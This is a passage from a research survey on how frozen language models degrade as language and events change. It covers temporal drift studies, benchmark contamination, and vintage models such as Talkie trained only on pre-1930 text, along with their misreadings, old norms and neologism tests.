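On the 2020 tweets, training on the older examples lowered the score by 29.6 points over five years, or 5.9 a year. On the 2015 tweets, training on the newer examples lowered it by 45.6 points, or 9.1 a year. The two yearly figures average 7.5, close to the 7.7 that Luu and colleagues calculated from all the years. The degradation score was 5.5 for identifying which news organization published an article, 1.4 for summarizing news and only 0.3 for predicting a restaurant review's star rating.

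Political tweets are a poor guide to language change, however. In 2015 the collection contained more than twice as many Republican tweets as Democratic ones, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A model that had learned to label unclear tweets "Republican" would have done badly in 2020 even if nobody had changed how they wrote. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in language from changes in the task, because they thought it would be hard to do.

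### A separate model for every year

The most systematic measurements come from Thomas and colleagues (October 2026). They used three large collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. For each year of each collection, they trained a new model with 411 million weights on about 8 billion tokens from that year alone, and tested it on every year in the same collection.

They compared the models by their excess loss over a model trained on the test year, L(s, t) − L(t, t). These invented losses per token illustrate why the subtraction is necessary:

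| Trained on text from | Loss on 2015 text | Loss on 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 2025 | 3.06 | 2.80 |

The 2015 model has a lower loss on the 2025 text (2.92) than on the 2015 text (3.00) because the 2025 text is easier to predict. A model trained on the 2025 text reaches a loss of 2.80 on it, so the 2015 model's excess loss there is 2.92 − 2.80 = 0.12. The 2025 model's excess loss on the 2015 text is 3.06 − 3.00 = 0.06. Losses on real web pages may also need this correction for difficulty, because pages in all three collections became longer and easier to compress over the years.

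Excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. It grew faster for text written after the training year than for text written before it. The pattern was the same in all three collections, although their makers had used different rules to select pages.

The years refer to when the pages were collected, and some pages had been online for a long time by then. This probably explains part of the difference between the two directions, because a 2020 collection still contains pages from 2014, while a 2014 collection contains none from 2020. The models also learned from a mix of different years' language, so a real ten-year gap may have a larger effect than the one measured.

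Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so excess loss can be compared with the older results. A 16 percent increase in perplexity corresponds to an excess loss of ln 1.16, or about 0.15 per word. The comparison is only rough because Lazaridou and colleagues' up-to-date model had also learned from older text.

Thomas and colleagues also measured how much the text itself had changed. They computed an embedding for each page and averaged the embeddings for each year. Within one collection, the average moved about as far from its 2013 position as two of the collections were from each other that year. A decade of change on the web was comparable to a change in the rules for choosing pages. The researchers could detect this change in the models' losses, but it was far smaller than a change of language.

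### Scores that change for other reasons

Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from 2026, and found opposite trends on two sets of questions. In StreamingQA, the model answers questions about events in news articles from 2007 to 2020 without seeing the articles. GPT-5.6 did better on the more recent articles. In SCIDOCA, the model reads paragraphs from scientific papers published between 2012 and 2025 with the citations hidden, and has to match each citation to a paper from a list of titles and abstracts. GPT-5.6 did worse on the more recent papers.

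Neither trend is good evidence about ageing, because most of these texts are older than the model's training cutoff. The news articles end about six years before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The scores must therefore depend largely on how the questions differ between years, or on how much the training text covers each year. Thomas and colleagues do not explain either trend. For the news questions, one plausible reason is that the web contains much more about the events of 2020 than about those of 2007. The citation task becomes harder if recent papers cite more works, because the choices include every work that the paper cites.

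Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 were tested on telling real Reddit posts from fake ones, based on a picture and a title. They were substantially more accurate on posts from 2019 than on posts from 2012, even though all the posts were older than the models' cutoff of August 2024. A frozen model's score on later text can also change in this way, and without a second model from the test year, it is hard to know how much of the change comes from the model's age.

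### Is it the language or the news?

Someone who maintains a model may want to know whether it is getting worse, and also whether a newer one would do better. The answers can differ, as Agarwal and Nenkova (2022), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, showed for four tasks in which the right answer does not depend on the date. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on labelled examples from one period at a time. The table gives F1 scores:

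| Task and years covered | Oldest examples, tested on the next period | Oldest examples, tested on the last period | Newest examples, tested on the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capital letters in news, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Detecting negative product reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Sorting news articles by section, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

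On later text, the model trained on the oldest examples was clearly worse at sorting articles and slightly worse at restoring capitals, but it scored higher on names and reviews. Training on newer examples improved results for the last period in all four tasks.

The scores for names must have risen mostly because the 2019 tweets were easier, not because of the model. Whatever year the training examples came from, the scores were 68 or 69 on tweets from 2018 and between 78 and 80 on tweets from 2019.

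These results are only partly reassuring, because the labelled examples were old but RoBERTa's original training text ran up to 2019 and overlapped with every test period. Agarwal and Nenkova also trained models that learned only from the labelled examples. These models' scores fell from 21.8 to 10.1 for names and from 59.7 to 48.0 for news sections. General training on a large collection of text therefore gives a model some protection, but it is less clear whether that text has to be recent.

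Agarwal and Nenkova think the date of the pretraining text matters little. They point to a system built on GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, which showed no significant decline in finding names in later tweets. But its score slipped from 55.2 to 54.1 on the 2019 tweets, where RoBERTa did so well. Training on newer labelled examples then raised its score by 9 points, compared with 2 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa is also a better model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the date matters.

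Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, looked more closely at why some tasks suffer and others don't. They fine-tuned ten models on tweets from before the test period, and then on an equal number of tweets that included some from the test period. Using only the older tweets lowered the average score by:

- 4.5 points for detecting hate speech
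- 2.4 points for finding names
- 1.7 points for deciding what a name refers to
- 0.8 points for identifying the topic
- −0.1 points for judging sentiment, which is a tiny improvement

The tasks with the largest losses depend on knowing about particular people and events. Sentiment classification does not, because a reader can usually tell whether a tweet is happy or angry from the rest of its words. In one example, the model had to decide whether "Aoki" in a tweet meant a Japanese manga series. It did not, because the tweet was about a television series then on air. All 30 runs got it wrong with the older tweets and right with some recent ones.

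The hate speech result most clearly suggests that language change is not the main cause of these losses. All the test tweets came from 4 to 14 March 2015, and the training tweets ended the day before. English did not change noticeably in those ten days. But many of the tweets were about contestants in a television cooking competition, and a model needs information about whom viewers were insulting that week. The share of hateful tweets had also changed. When the researchers made that share equal in both sets of training tweets, the advantage of using recent tweets fell from 5.2 to 3.1 percent.

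### Do words with changed senses cause errors?

Only a few studies connect a model's errors directly to semantic change. In *Improving Temporal Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models with Lexical Semantic Change*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2022) used BERT, a 2018 Google model, and abstracts of scientific papers. They first looked for words whose use had changed. They grouped each candidate word's occurrences by similarity of embeddings, then compared the groups' shares in different periods. Their formula is closely related to the one for the degree of change in the 2020 competition.

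They then hid 15 percent of the words in abstracts from 2017, 2019 and 2021 and had BERT predict them. In one version they hid words at random, and in the other three they hid frequent words, words important to the topic, or words whose use had changed. BERT's predictions were worse on later abstracts in all four versions, and they were by far the worst for words whose use had changed.

This is consistent with semantic change causing errors, but does not prove it. A word whose use changes may already have many uses, which would make it hard to predict in any year. Only a comparison with a model trained on text from 2021 could rule out this explanation. The groups of occurrences may also reflect new research topics rather than new senses, a problem that affects most automatic measures of semantic change.

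A second experiment provides somewhat better evidence. Su and colleagues trained BERT further on unlabelled abstracts, fine-tuned it on labelled ones from earlier years, and tested how well it classified abstracts from 2021:

| Unlabelled abstracts from | Words hidden at random | Changed words hidden first |
|---|---|---|
| The same years as the labelled ones | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| 2021 | 84.4 | 86.3 |

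When the hidden words were chosen at random, training on recent abstracts worked no better than training on older ones. Recent abstracts helped only when the training concentrated on words whose use had changed, and then by 0.7 points. So the model gained something from learning the recent uses of those words, but more than half of the total 1.9-point improvement came without any recent text. *Efficient Continue Training of Temporal Language Model with Structural Information* reports a similar link between models' performance and words whose grammatical use has changed.

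Over a few years, names, events and topics explain much more of the measured decline than new word senses do. New senses can still cause errors, but they are rare in any short period, and the tests described here mostly measure broad judgments about a text, such as its topic, which a reader can often get right while misunderstanding one word.

### When the fault lies in the test

Some of the decline may occur because models have memorized older test questions, not because later text is harder for them. Developers collect training text from the web, where many test questions and their answers are published. A model may have seen these during training, but it can't have seen questions published after its cutoff.

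Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, checked this with LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems on which earlier researchers had found a clear decline after the cutoff. They had a language model reword 400 of the problems so that the same programs would still solve them. On the reworded problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear decline.

They found the same contrast with questions based on papers in mathematics and physics. When the questions were abstracts with some words left out, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. When the questions were multi-step problems that a language model had written from the papers' results, accuracy did not decline. It averaged 2.2 points higher after the cutoff across eight models and both subjects, possibly because the later papers led to easier problems.

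Rewording did not always remove the decline, and questions about recent events require recent knowledge however they are worded. On multiple-choice questions about events listed in Wikipedia, rewording reduced one model's decline from 2.7 to 0.6 points and another's from 7.6 to 5.0, and turned a third model's decline of 1.0 into a gain of 2.8.

To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers from the public training text of the model OLMo 2 and estimated which training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential in 77.5 percent of cases for the questions with missing words, but in only 17.5 percent for the generated problems. The difference is large, though the sample of papers is small.

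A frozen model's drop in performance just after its cutoff may therefore partly reflect the loss of an unfair advantage. However, the model that reworded the questions had learned the language of roughly the same period as the models under test. It may have replaced unfamiliar expressions with familiar ones, removing difficulties that a frozen model would have with the original text. This probably matters little for programming problems from 2023 but could matter a great deal for ordinary writing from 2123.

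Answer keys can also go out of date. *SelfAware*, a question set published in 2023, still gives China as the world's most populated country, although India has overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five widely used question sets and picked out the questions whose answers can change. By July 2025, between 24 and 64 percent of the answers to these questions were out of date. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 17 to 24 percent of these questions. These figures are approximate because the researchers found the current answers with an automatic search that was right about 90 percent of the time.

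If a frozen model is graded with an old answer key, the answers that were right when it was trained still count as correct, so its score stays the same while its answers become less accurate. Anyone tracking a frozen model over decades would have to write new questions and answers in the language of each period.

### What new weights would repair

Updating a model's weights can recover some of the lost performance. Lazaridou and colleagues kept training their outdated model on each new article as it arrived. Its perplexity on new and newly common words fell from 110 to 66, although its overall perplexity hardly moved, from 22.5 to 22.2. Updating less than 0.1% of the weights worked almost as well as updating all of them. But the updated model also became worse at predicting older text, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting.

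Training a model on more recent text often does little for a specific task. Luu and colleagues gave GPT-2 unlabelled tweets from 2020 before fine-tuning it on labelled political tweets from 2015. This raised its score on the 2020 tweets only from 48.4 to 50.8, while fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 raised it to 78.0. In another task, the model classified technical terms in computer science abstracts from 2010 to 2016 after learning from labelled abstracts of the 1980s and 1990s. Extra training on recent scientific papers raised its score from 57.2 to 66.8, but papers from before 2000 raised it to 66.4. The gain came from training on scientific writing, and the date of that writing made almost no difference.

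Recent labelled examples help more, and a model can sometimes label them itself. Agarwal and Nenkova had their fine-tuned models label newer text, then trained new models on it. For finding names in tweets, this worked slightly better than using new labels from people. RoBERTa gained an average of 1.8 points with the model's labels and 1.4 with people's.

Another method uses what researchers call time vectors. They train a copy of a model on text from one period and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

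time vector = weights after training on the period − original weights

Adding this difference to the original model adapts it to the period, and mixing two such differences can adapt it to a period in between. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that such updates also help with later text, but a frozen model gets none of these repairs.

### Why the curves cannot be extended to centuries

Suppose a model's perplexity starts at 18.4 and rises by 16 percent in two years, roughly as it did on Lazaridou and colleagues' larger news collection. If it then rises by the same amount every two years, it will be about 460 after 300 years. If it rises by the same percentage, it will be more than 80 billion, which is absurd, because guessing at random among the model's 50,000 or so tokens would give a perplexity of only about 50,000. A curve that levels off after twenty years would fit two years of data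 just as well, so the forecast depends on a choice of curve that the data can't settle.

The causes of the decline also work at different speeds. The people in the news change within years or decades, and once almost none of those currently in the news appear in the training text, this source of error can hardly get worse. Speakers replace basic words much more slowly. At the average rate Lees found, they replace fewer than one in 2,000 in two years, which no test of this kind could detect, but about 6 percent in 300 years. New senses may stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, as Feltgen and colleagues found for French expressions. A curve over a few years therefore mostly reflects causes whose effects will level off, and shows very little about those whose effects will keep adding up.

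Even short forecasts are difficult. Thomas and colleagues tried to predict the scores of 19 models on 12 sets of dated questions one year ahead. Their average error was 2.8 percentage points when they extended a straight line through the earlier scores, but only 2.0 when they assumed that the score would stay the same. The questions also changed in difficulty from year to year, as they would for a frozen model. To observe a gap of a century, researchers need a vintage model, whose training text ended that long ago.

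## What does a model trained only on old text make of the present?

Talkie is a vintage model whose training text ends in 1930. Its users today are about as far in time from that text as users in the 2120s would be from the training text of a model frozen in 2026. But vintage models are much weaker than current ones, so it is often hard to tell whether a mistake comes from the age of the training text or from a lack of ability. The most useful results come from comparing a vintage model with a similar modern one, or from giving the same model a task in both old and new wording.

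### Making a chatbot from old books

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they know of. They trained it on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, with a cutoff at the end of 1930 because later works are still under copyright in the United States. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, which was trained almost entirely on books from Harvard's library. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of models with different cutoffs.

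| Model | Weights | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |

A newly trained model can only continue a text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers usually train it further on requests paired with good replies written by modern people or models. Training a vintage model this way would introduce modern vocabulary and modern ideas of what a good reply looks like.

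Talkie's developers first took requests and replies from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Talkie answer new requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, judge the answers. Training on these judgments raised Talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on conversations between Talkie and another Claude model. The developers acknowledge that this gave Talkie some modern habits. An earlier, smaller version given the same kind of training answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles.

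Luo and colleagues were stricter, taking TypewriterLM's example replies from texts written before 1914. A program rejected any reply containing a word that was not in its source passage, apart from common function words such as "the". A Claude model wrote matching questions for the first 1,000 replies, and people checked them. TypewriterLM learned from these examples to write questions itself, which produced another 287,860 pairs. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth's *History LLMs* reports that the Zurich team used only texts from before the cutoff for both stages of Ranke-4B's training.

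### Predicting descriptions of later events

The most common test of a vintage model measures, in bits per byte, how poorly the model predicts descriptions of historical events. Levine and colleagues used nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Talkie's average bits per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

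Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on several models, with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025:

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 41% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 30% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 40% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 19% |

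The Wikipedia descriptions are all in modern English, including those of events in 1750, so the style is much the same before and after each cutoff. The increases therefore don't measure language change. The main difference is that the models' training text covers the earlier events but not the later ones. Some later descriptions also contain new words, and the averages do not separate the effect of new words from that of new facts.

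The same study's results for Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, support this reading. The model predicted events from all three centuries about equally well up to its 2023 cutoff. For later events, its figure rose by 42 percent, from 0.86 to 1.21. English hardly changed in those two years, yet the increase was as large as Talkie's over 95 years. Only 38 events fell after Llama's cutoff, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that unfamiliar events alone could produce an increase of this size. The levelling off in Talkie's curve is therefore not evidence that later language stops getting harder to understand.

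These tests can also reveal whether later text has slipped into the training data. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Such text can get in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a modern edition of an old book has a new introduction. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM had learned about Czechoslovakia, founded in 1918, to a series of reports on mineral resources. The series began in 1882, and the catalogue gave that date for later volumes too.

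To estimate how much later text had leaked into the training data, researchers asked several vintage chatbots about 1,744 events. Talkie gave at least some correct information beyond what was in the question for 53.3 percent of events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of events after it. The leak seems to be small for major events, but the test did not cover word senses. Any later senses that leaked in would make a vintage model look better at reading modern English than a model trained only on old text would be.

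### Age, topic and style

Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of Talkie to separate the effects of age from those of ability. The twin has the same design and used the same amount of computing power, but it learned from web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests of knowledge, but removing the many questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models scored about the same on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

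The other half of the gap may have little to do with age. Because nothing was published digitally in 1930, Talkie's text came from scanned pages, and the software that transcribes them makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on scanned text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 percent. The developers suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain why Talkie still trails on some tests. A model frozen in 2026 would not have learned from text with so many transcription errors.

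Luo and colleagues tried to separate unfamiliar topics from unfamiliar style. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday situation. From about 10,000 examples they removed those that required knowledge from after 1800, which left 5,362 on subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote these in old-fashioned prose, turning "baking cookies", for example, into "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 usable examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

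| Model | Cutoff | All examples | Timeless topics, modern prose | Timeless topics, old prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |

Removing modern topics barely changed the models' scores, but rewriting the examples in old prose lowered the scores of the two modern models and raised those of TypewriterLM and GPT-1900. If the rewriting had only made the examples harder or easier, all the scores would have moved in the same direction.

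Each question on the test has four possible endings, so guessing would give a score of 25. TypewriterLM scored 15.0 points above that on old prose and 11.2 on modern prose, so its advantage over guessing was about a quarter smaller on modern prose. For Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, the advantage was about 30 percent smaller on old prose. Talkie, the strongest of the vintage models, showed no significant difference between the two, so it could read descriptions of ordinary life in the English of a century later about as well as in older English.

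This is encouraging for frozen models, but the test has weaknesses. Rewriting changed some of the objects as well as the style, so that one version has a hearth where the other has an oven. The old prose is a modern model's imitation. The two averages for timeless topics come from sets of different sizes, although the significance tests compared the same 2,048 examples in both versions. The examples were not chosen to include words whose meanings have changed, so a model could do well without knowing any new senses.

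### Familiar words with later meanings

*Wieszcz-XIX* describes three small models trained on Polish published from 1800 to 1918. The largest, with 349 million weights, was tested on 14 terms from after 1918 and 14 from its own period, each in a sentence written in period style. It scored 3.95 bits per byte on the later terms and 0.89 on the older ones (lower means better prediction). Bielik, a modern Polish model, scored 1.26 and 1.39 respectively.

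Some of the later terms in the first set were also used to filter modern documents out of the training text, which might have exaggerated the effect. A second set, which contained no filter terms and included the Polish words for "radar", "laser" and "helicopter", gave almost the same result, 4.00.

Scores differ widely between kinds of terms, which can't be seen from the averages. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17. "Druga wojna światowa" ("Second World War") scored only 0.73, less than the average term from the model's own period, even though the model had never read about that war. All three words in the phrase were ordinary in 1900. A system that flagged high scores would catch the abbreviation but miss the phrase.

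When a phrase consists of familiar words, the model can connect it with something older. Given a sentence about when the Berlin Wall fell, it supplied the year 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if this were a union between royal houses. For the Warsaw Uprising (1944), it gave the date of an earlier uprising in 1830 and 1831. The false dates alone prove little, because such a small model also produces false statements about its own period. The choice of an older wall, union or uprising is more informative, because it shows how a model trained only on old text can interpret a sentence about the present.

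A well-known exchange with Talkie follows the same pattern. An online forum user asked it what the future held for computers. Talkie replied that they might work in offices that needed calculations done, with steady employment and hours from ten to six. When the user asked about digital computers, Talkie said that these "perform their operations by means of the fingers alone", unlike computers who use machines.

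In 1930 a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and "digital" could mean "of the fingers". Talkie combined the two old senses into a new phrase consistent with its first answer. Neither question contained a clue that the user meant a machine, and a well-read person in 1930 might have understood them the same way. A question about a computer that would not switch on would have been a fairer test of whether Talkie could work out the new sense.

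The exchange is an anecdote. Talkie's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and the post does not show how often Talkie gives this answer. People are also more likely to share a funny answer than a sensible one.

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar misreading while preparing an experiment for *Time Machine Experiments*. To see how Talkie would judge abortion, they had it complete a sentence that began "For a woman to end a pregnancy is". Talkie completed it as if it were about childbirth, which does end a pregnancy, so they changed the wording to "deliberately end a pregnancy". The extra word was enough, but the researchers knew what they had meant and were checking the answers for signs of a misunderstanding.

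Vintage models may also default to senses that were already old at their cutoff. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM for the meanings of nine words that had changed during the Industrial Revolution. It described a "train" as carriages behind a locomotive, but a "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses, although railway coaches had been common for decades by 1913. For "matches", it gave the act of matching things and left out the matches used to light fires. This is weak evidence, because it comes from nine questions to one small model, and a different prompt might bring out a different sense.

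One likely reason is that most of TypewriterLM's training text dates from the nineteenth century. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), a summary of an essay on vintage models, similarly points out that 1930 is only the latest date of Talkie's texts. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) criticizes the tagline "an LM from 1930" for suggesting that users are talking with someone from the past. A model's usual English may therefore be older than its cutoff suggests. This problem should be smaller for current models because they learn mainly from web pages, most of them written within a few decades.

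Another difference is that Talkie can't work out its own training cutoff. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey* quotes Duvenaud, one of Talkie's developers, as saying that it is not yet smart enough to do so. Its training text also contains almost nothing about language models, whereas a model frozen in 2026 has been trained on a great deal of text about training cutoffs and words that changed their meaning. If users told that model the year was 2126, it could at least allow for the possibility that "computer" might mean something new. Talkie may therefore misread such words more often than a stronger frozen model would.

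### Do these models keep old norms?

Talkie's developers warn that it reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on and may offend people. Göttlich and colleagues write that models like theirs reproduce the moral judgments of a period more reliably than modern models with special prompts do, but they give no figures in that article.

The best evidence comes from Yakura and colleagues, who needed examples of Talkie's moral views for a study of how people imagine the past. They took 12 questions from American opinion surveys and turned them into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed each sentence 25 times, each time giving a verdict and then a reason. The researchers chose one completion per model, usually one that agreed with the majority.

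The two models gave opposite answers to 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie chose "unsuccessful" to describe marriage between people of different races, on the grounds that racial differences were hostile to harmony. It called spanking a misbehaving child justifiable, although its answers to that question were split.

The result of ten out of 12 does not show how often the models would disagree about moral questions in general, because the researchers chose controversial subjects and picked some of the questions from a list of those on which public opinion had moved furthest. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so the researchers had to restrict its answers to two options.

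It is less clear whether Talkie's views match those of people in 1930. Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls first held between 1936 and 1969. Talkie agreed with the majority in the earliest available poll on five of them. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 36 percent of the time. The polls are also later than Talkie's texts, so opinion may have changed in between. The people who wrote and published before 1931 were not a representative sample of the population.

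The study's participants also talked freely with Talkie. They often pointed out that its answers supported equality in general but included judgments about particular groups that contradicted this. Many writers before 1931 contradicted themselves in the same way. Users would discover this older standard of equality only by asking about specific cases.

Participants could learn to predict these judgments fairly well. They had three attempts at guessing each verdict and the reason for it, with feedback after each. Their best attempts averaged 4.27 out of 5 for Talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. But they knew that Talkie's texts were old, and people today have some idea of what the early twentieth century was like.

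The Polish models also reproduce the prejudices of the period they were trained on. When the prompt was "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. Given 2,577 neutral prompts, the largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 continuations. The researcher read 32 of these and judged three prejudiced, but the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

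The evidence that vintage models carry old norms is consistent but thin. It could also understate the effect for Talkie, because a modern model judged Talkie's answers during training and may have rewarded more modern attitudes. Luo and colleagues add that later social values could have leaked into a vintage model's training text unnoticed, because finding them would require asking the right questions and judging the answers.

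### Modern models writing as the past

Current models are much better at the reverse task, writing as if from the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question describes a setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a religious magazine of 1903, and the model has to give an answer that fits it. The researchers avoided famous works, which models might have memorized.

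The first test compared the probabilities that models gave to the real answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, the version of Talkie without chat training ranked the real answer first 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for its modern twin. Talkie's training had made it better at recognizing period prose.

The ranking changed when the models had to write their own answers. The first three columns give scores out of 100, and the last shows how many years too modern the style was on average:

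| Model | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Knowledge and reasoning | Years too modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

Talkie beat GPT-4o at writing passages but was far behind the newest models on every measure, including style. Training only on old text does not teach a model to tell the 1840s from the 1920s. The newer models seem to adapt to the setting they are given. GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when Underwood and colleagues swapped the settings between questions.

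Even the best models write recognizable imitations of old prose. The researchers set the scale for passages so that real period texts would average 90, and the best model scored 71.7. The models exaggerate whatever makes old prose seem old, such as by adding "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them or by making female characters too pious. Claude models judged the content of the answers, so the study left out Anthropic's models. Human readers' preferences broadly agreed with the scores, and gaps of 11 points or more were statistically reliable.

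Talkie, by contrast, has no writing from 2026 to imitate. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes Talkie's description of that year, in which Europe has a billion inhabitants and steamships travel between London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five days in 1930, so the crossing Talkie predicted for 2026 was slower than the fastest ones at its own cutoff.

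## Can a frozen model learn a new meaning from the text in front of it?

Talkie took a "computer" to be a person because nothing in the question pointed to a machine. Most text contains more clues than that question did, and users can add others, such as a definition. Whether the word looks new greatly affects how often a frozen model uses these clues correctly.

### How context overrides a stored meaning

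A language model starts from the same stored embedding for a word wherever the word occurs. Its later layers adjust that representation using the other words in the text. Near "river", the representation of "bank" shifts towards the meaning "edge of the water", and near "loan" towards the financial meaning.

Nobody programs a model to weigh up senses explicitly, but a simple rule describes what a good reader would do:

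odds of the new sense after reading = odds before reading × (probability of the sentence under the new sense ÷ probability under the old sense)

A model with a 1976 cutoff might start with odds of 1 to 999 that "cloud" means something other than the thing in the sky. The sentence "I moved my photos to the cloud before wiping the camera" might be 100,000 times as likely if a cloud is some kind of storage, which would raise the odds to about 100 to 1 in favour of the new sense. If the model instead read "the cloud was down all morning", the odds would stay at 1 to 999 even if the writer meant that a computer service had failed, because the sentence could just as well describe mist on a hillside.

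A new sense of a familiar word is harder to notice than an unknown word, because an unknown word has no old sense to compete with the right one.

### Words that are new in form

The most detailed test of new words uses Korean. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 neologisms from newspapers, online comments, conversations, web searches and published word lists, and dated each by its earliest known use. One is "hokangseu", a blend of "hotel" and the French "vacances" that means a holiday spent at a nearby hotel.

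They tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026. For each model, they separated the words that appeared before its cutoff from those that appeared after it. The models had to define a word on its own, define it with one example sentence, and choose the right word for a gap from four options. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

| Models and task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
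|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models: define the word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 |
| 13 proprietary models: define it with one example | 51.7 | 31.2 |
| 13 proprietary models: choose the word for a gap | 91.1 | 83.3 |
| 8 downloadable models: define the word alone | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 downloadable models: define it with one example | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| 8 downloadable models: choose the word for a gap | 76.5 | 59.8 |

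One example sentence nearly triples the proprietary models' success rate with later words, but they still fail to define more than two-thirds of them. Choosing a word to fill a gap is much easier, partly because a model can often rule out the wrong options without being able to explain the right one. Even for words that a model had failed to define, it chose correctly 85.9 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

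Understanding a request probably requires something between the two, because a reader can often act on a rough idea of what a word means. The table counts only definitions that another language model marked as exactly right. With one example sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in the test, defined 42 percent of later words exactly and another 28 percent partly. The test included only 53 such words for this model, because few new words with known dates are more recent than the newest models.

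Models also did badly on words from just before their cutoffs. When five of them were examined year by year, they could define only 13 to 30 percent of the words from their own cutoff year. New words are rare at first, so a model's vocabulary in effect stops growing somewhat before its training text ends. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *KoNeoBench*, which covers 1,785 Korean neologisms from 2020 to 2024. Most of their nine models were released after most of the words had appeared, yet average scores on most tasks were only about 30 to 50 out of 100.

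KoAGE covers only words that are new in form. Kim and colleagues left out old words with new senses because it is fairly easy to find when a new form first appeared, but harder to date when a new sense became established. They may have missed errors similar to one they report for the abbreviation "naesegabul". It looks like the Korean words for "afterlife" and "advance on wages" joined together, and models interpreted it that way instead of recovering the phrase it stands for.

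### Old words with new senses

In Chinese, "yang yu" means "to farm fish", but people now also use it to mean keeping several romantic prospects interested at once. *CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) includes 4,759 Chinese neologisms, of which 850 are existing words that gained a new meaning in this way. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly defined 54.9 percent of the 850. Native speakers who knew internet slang well scored 83 percent on a sample.

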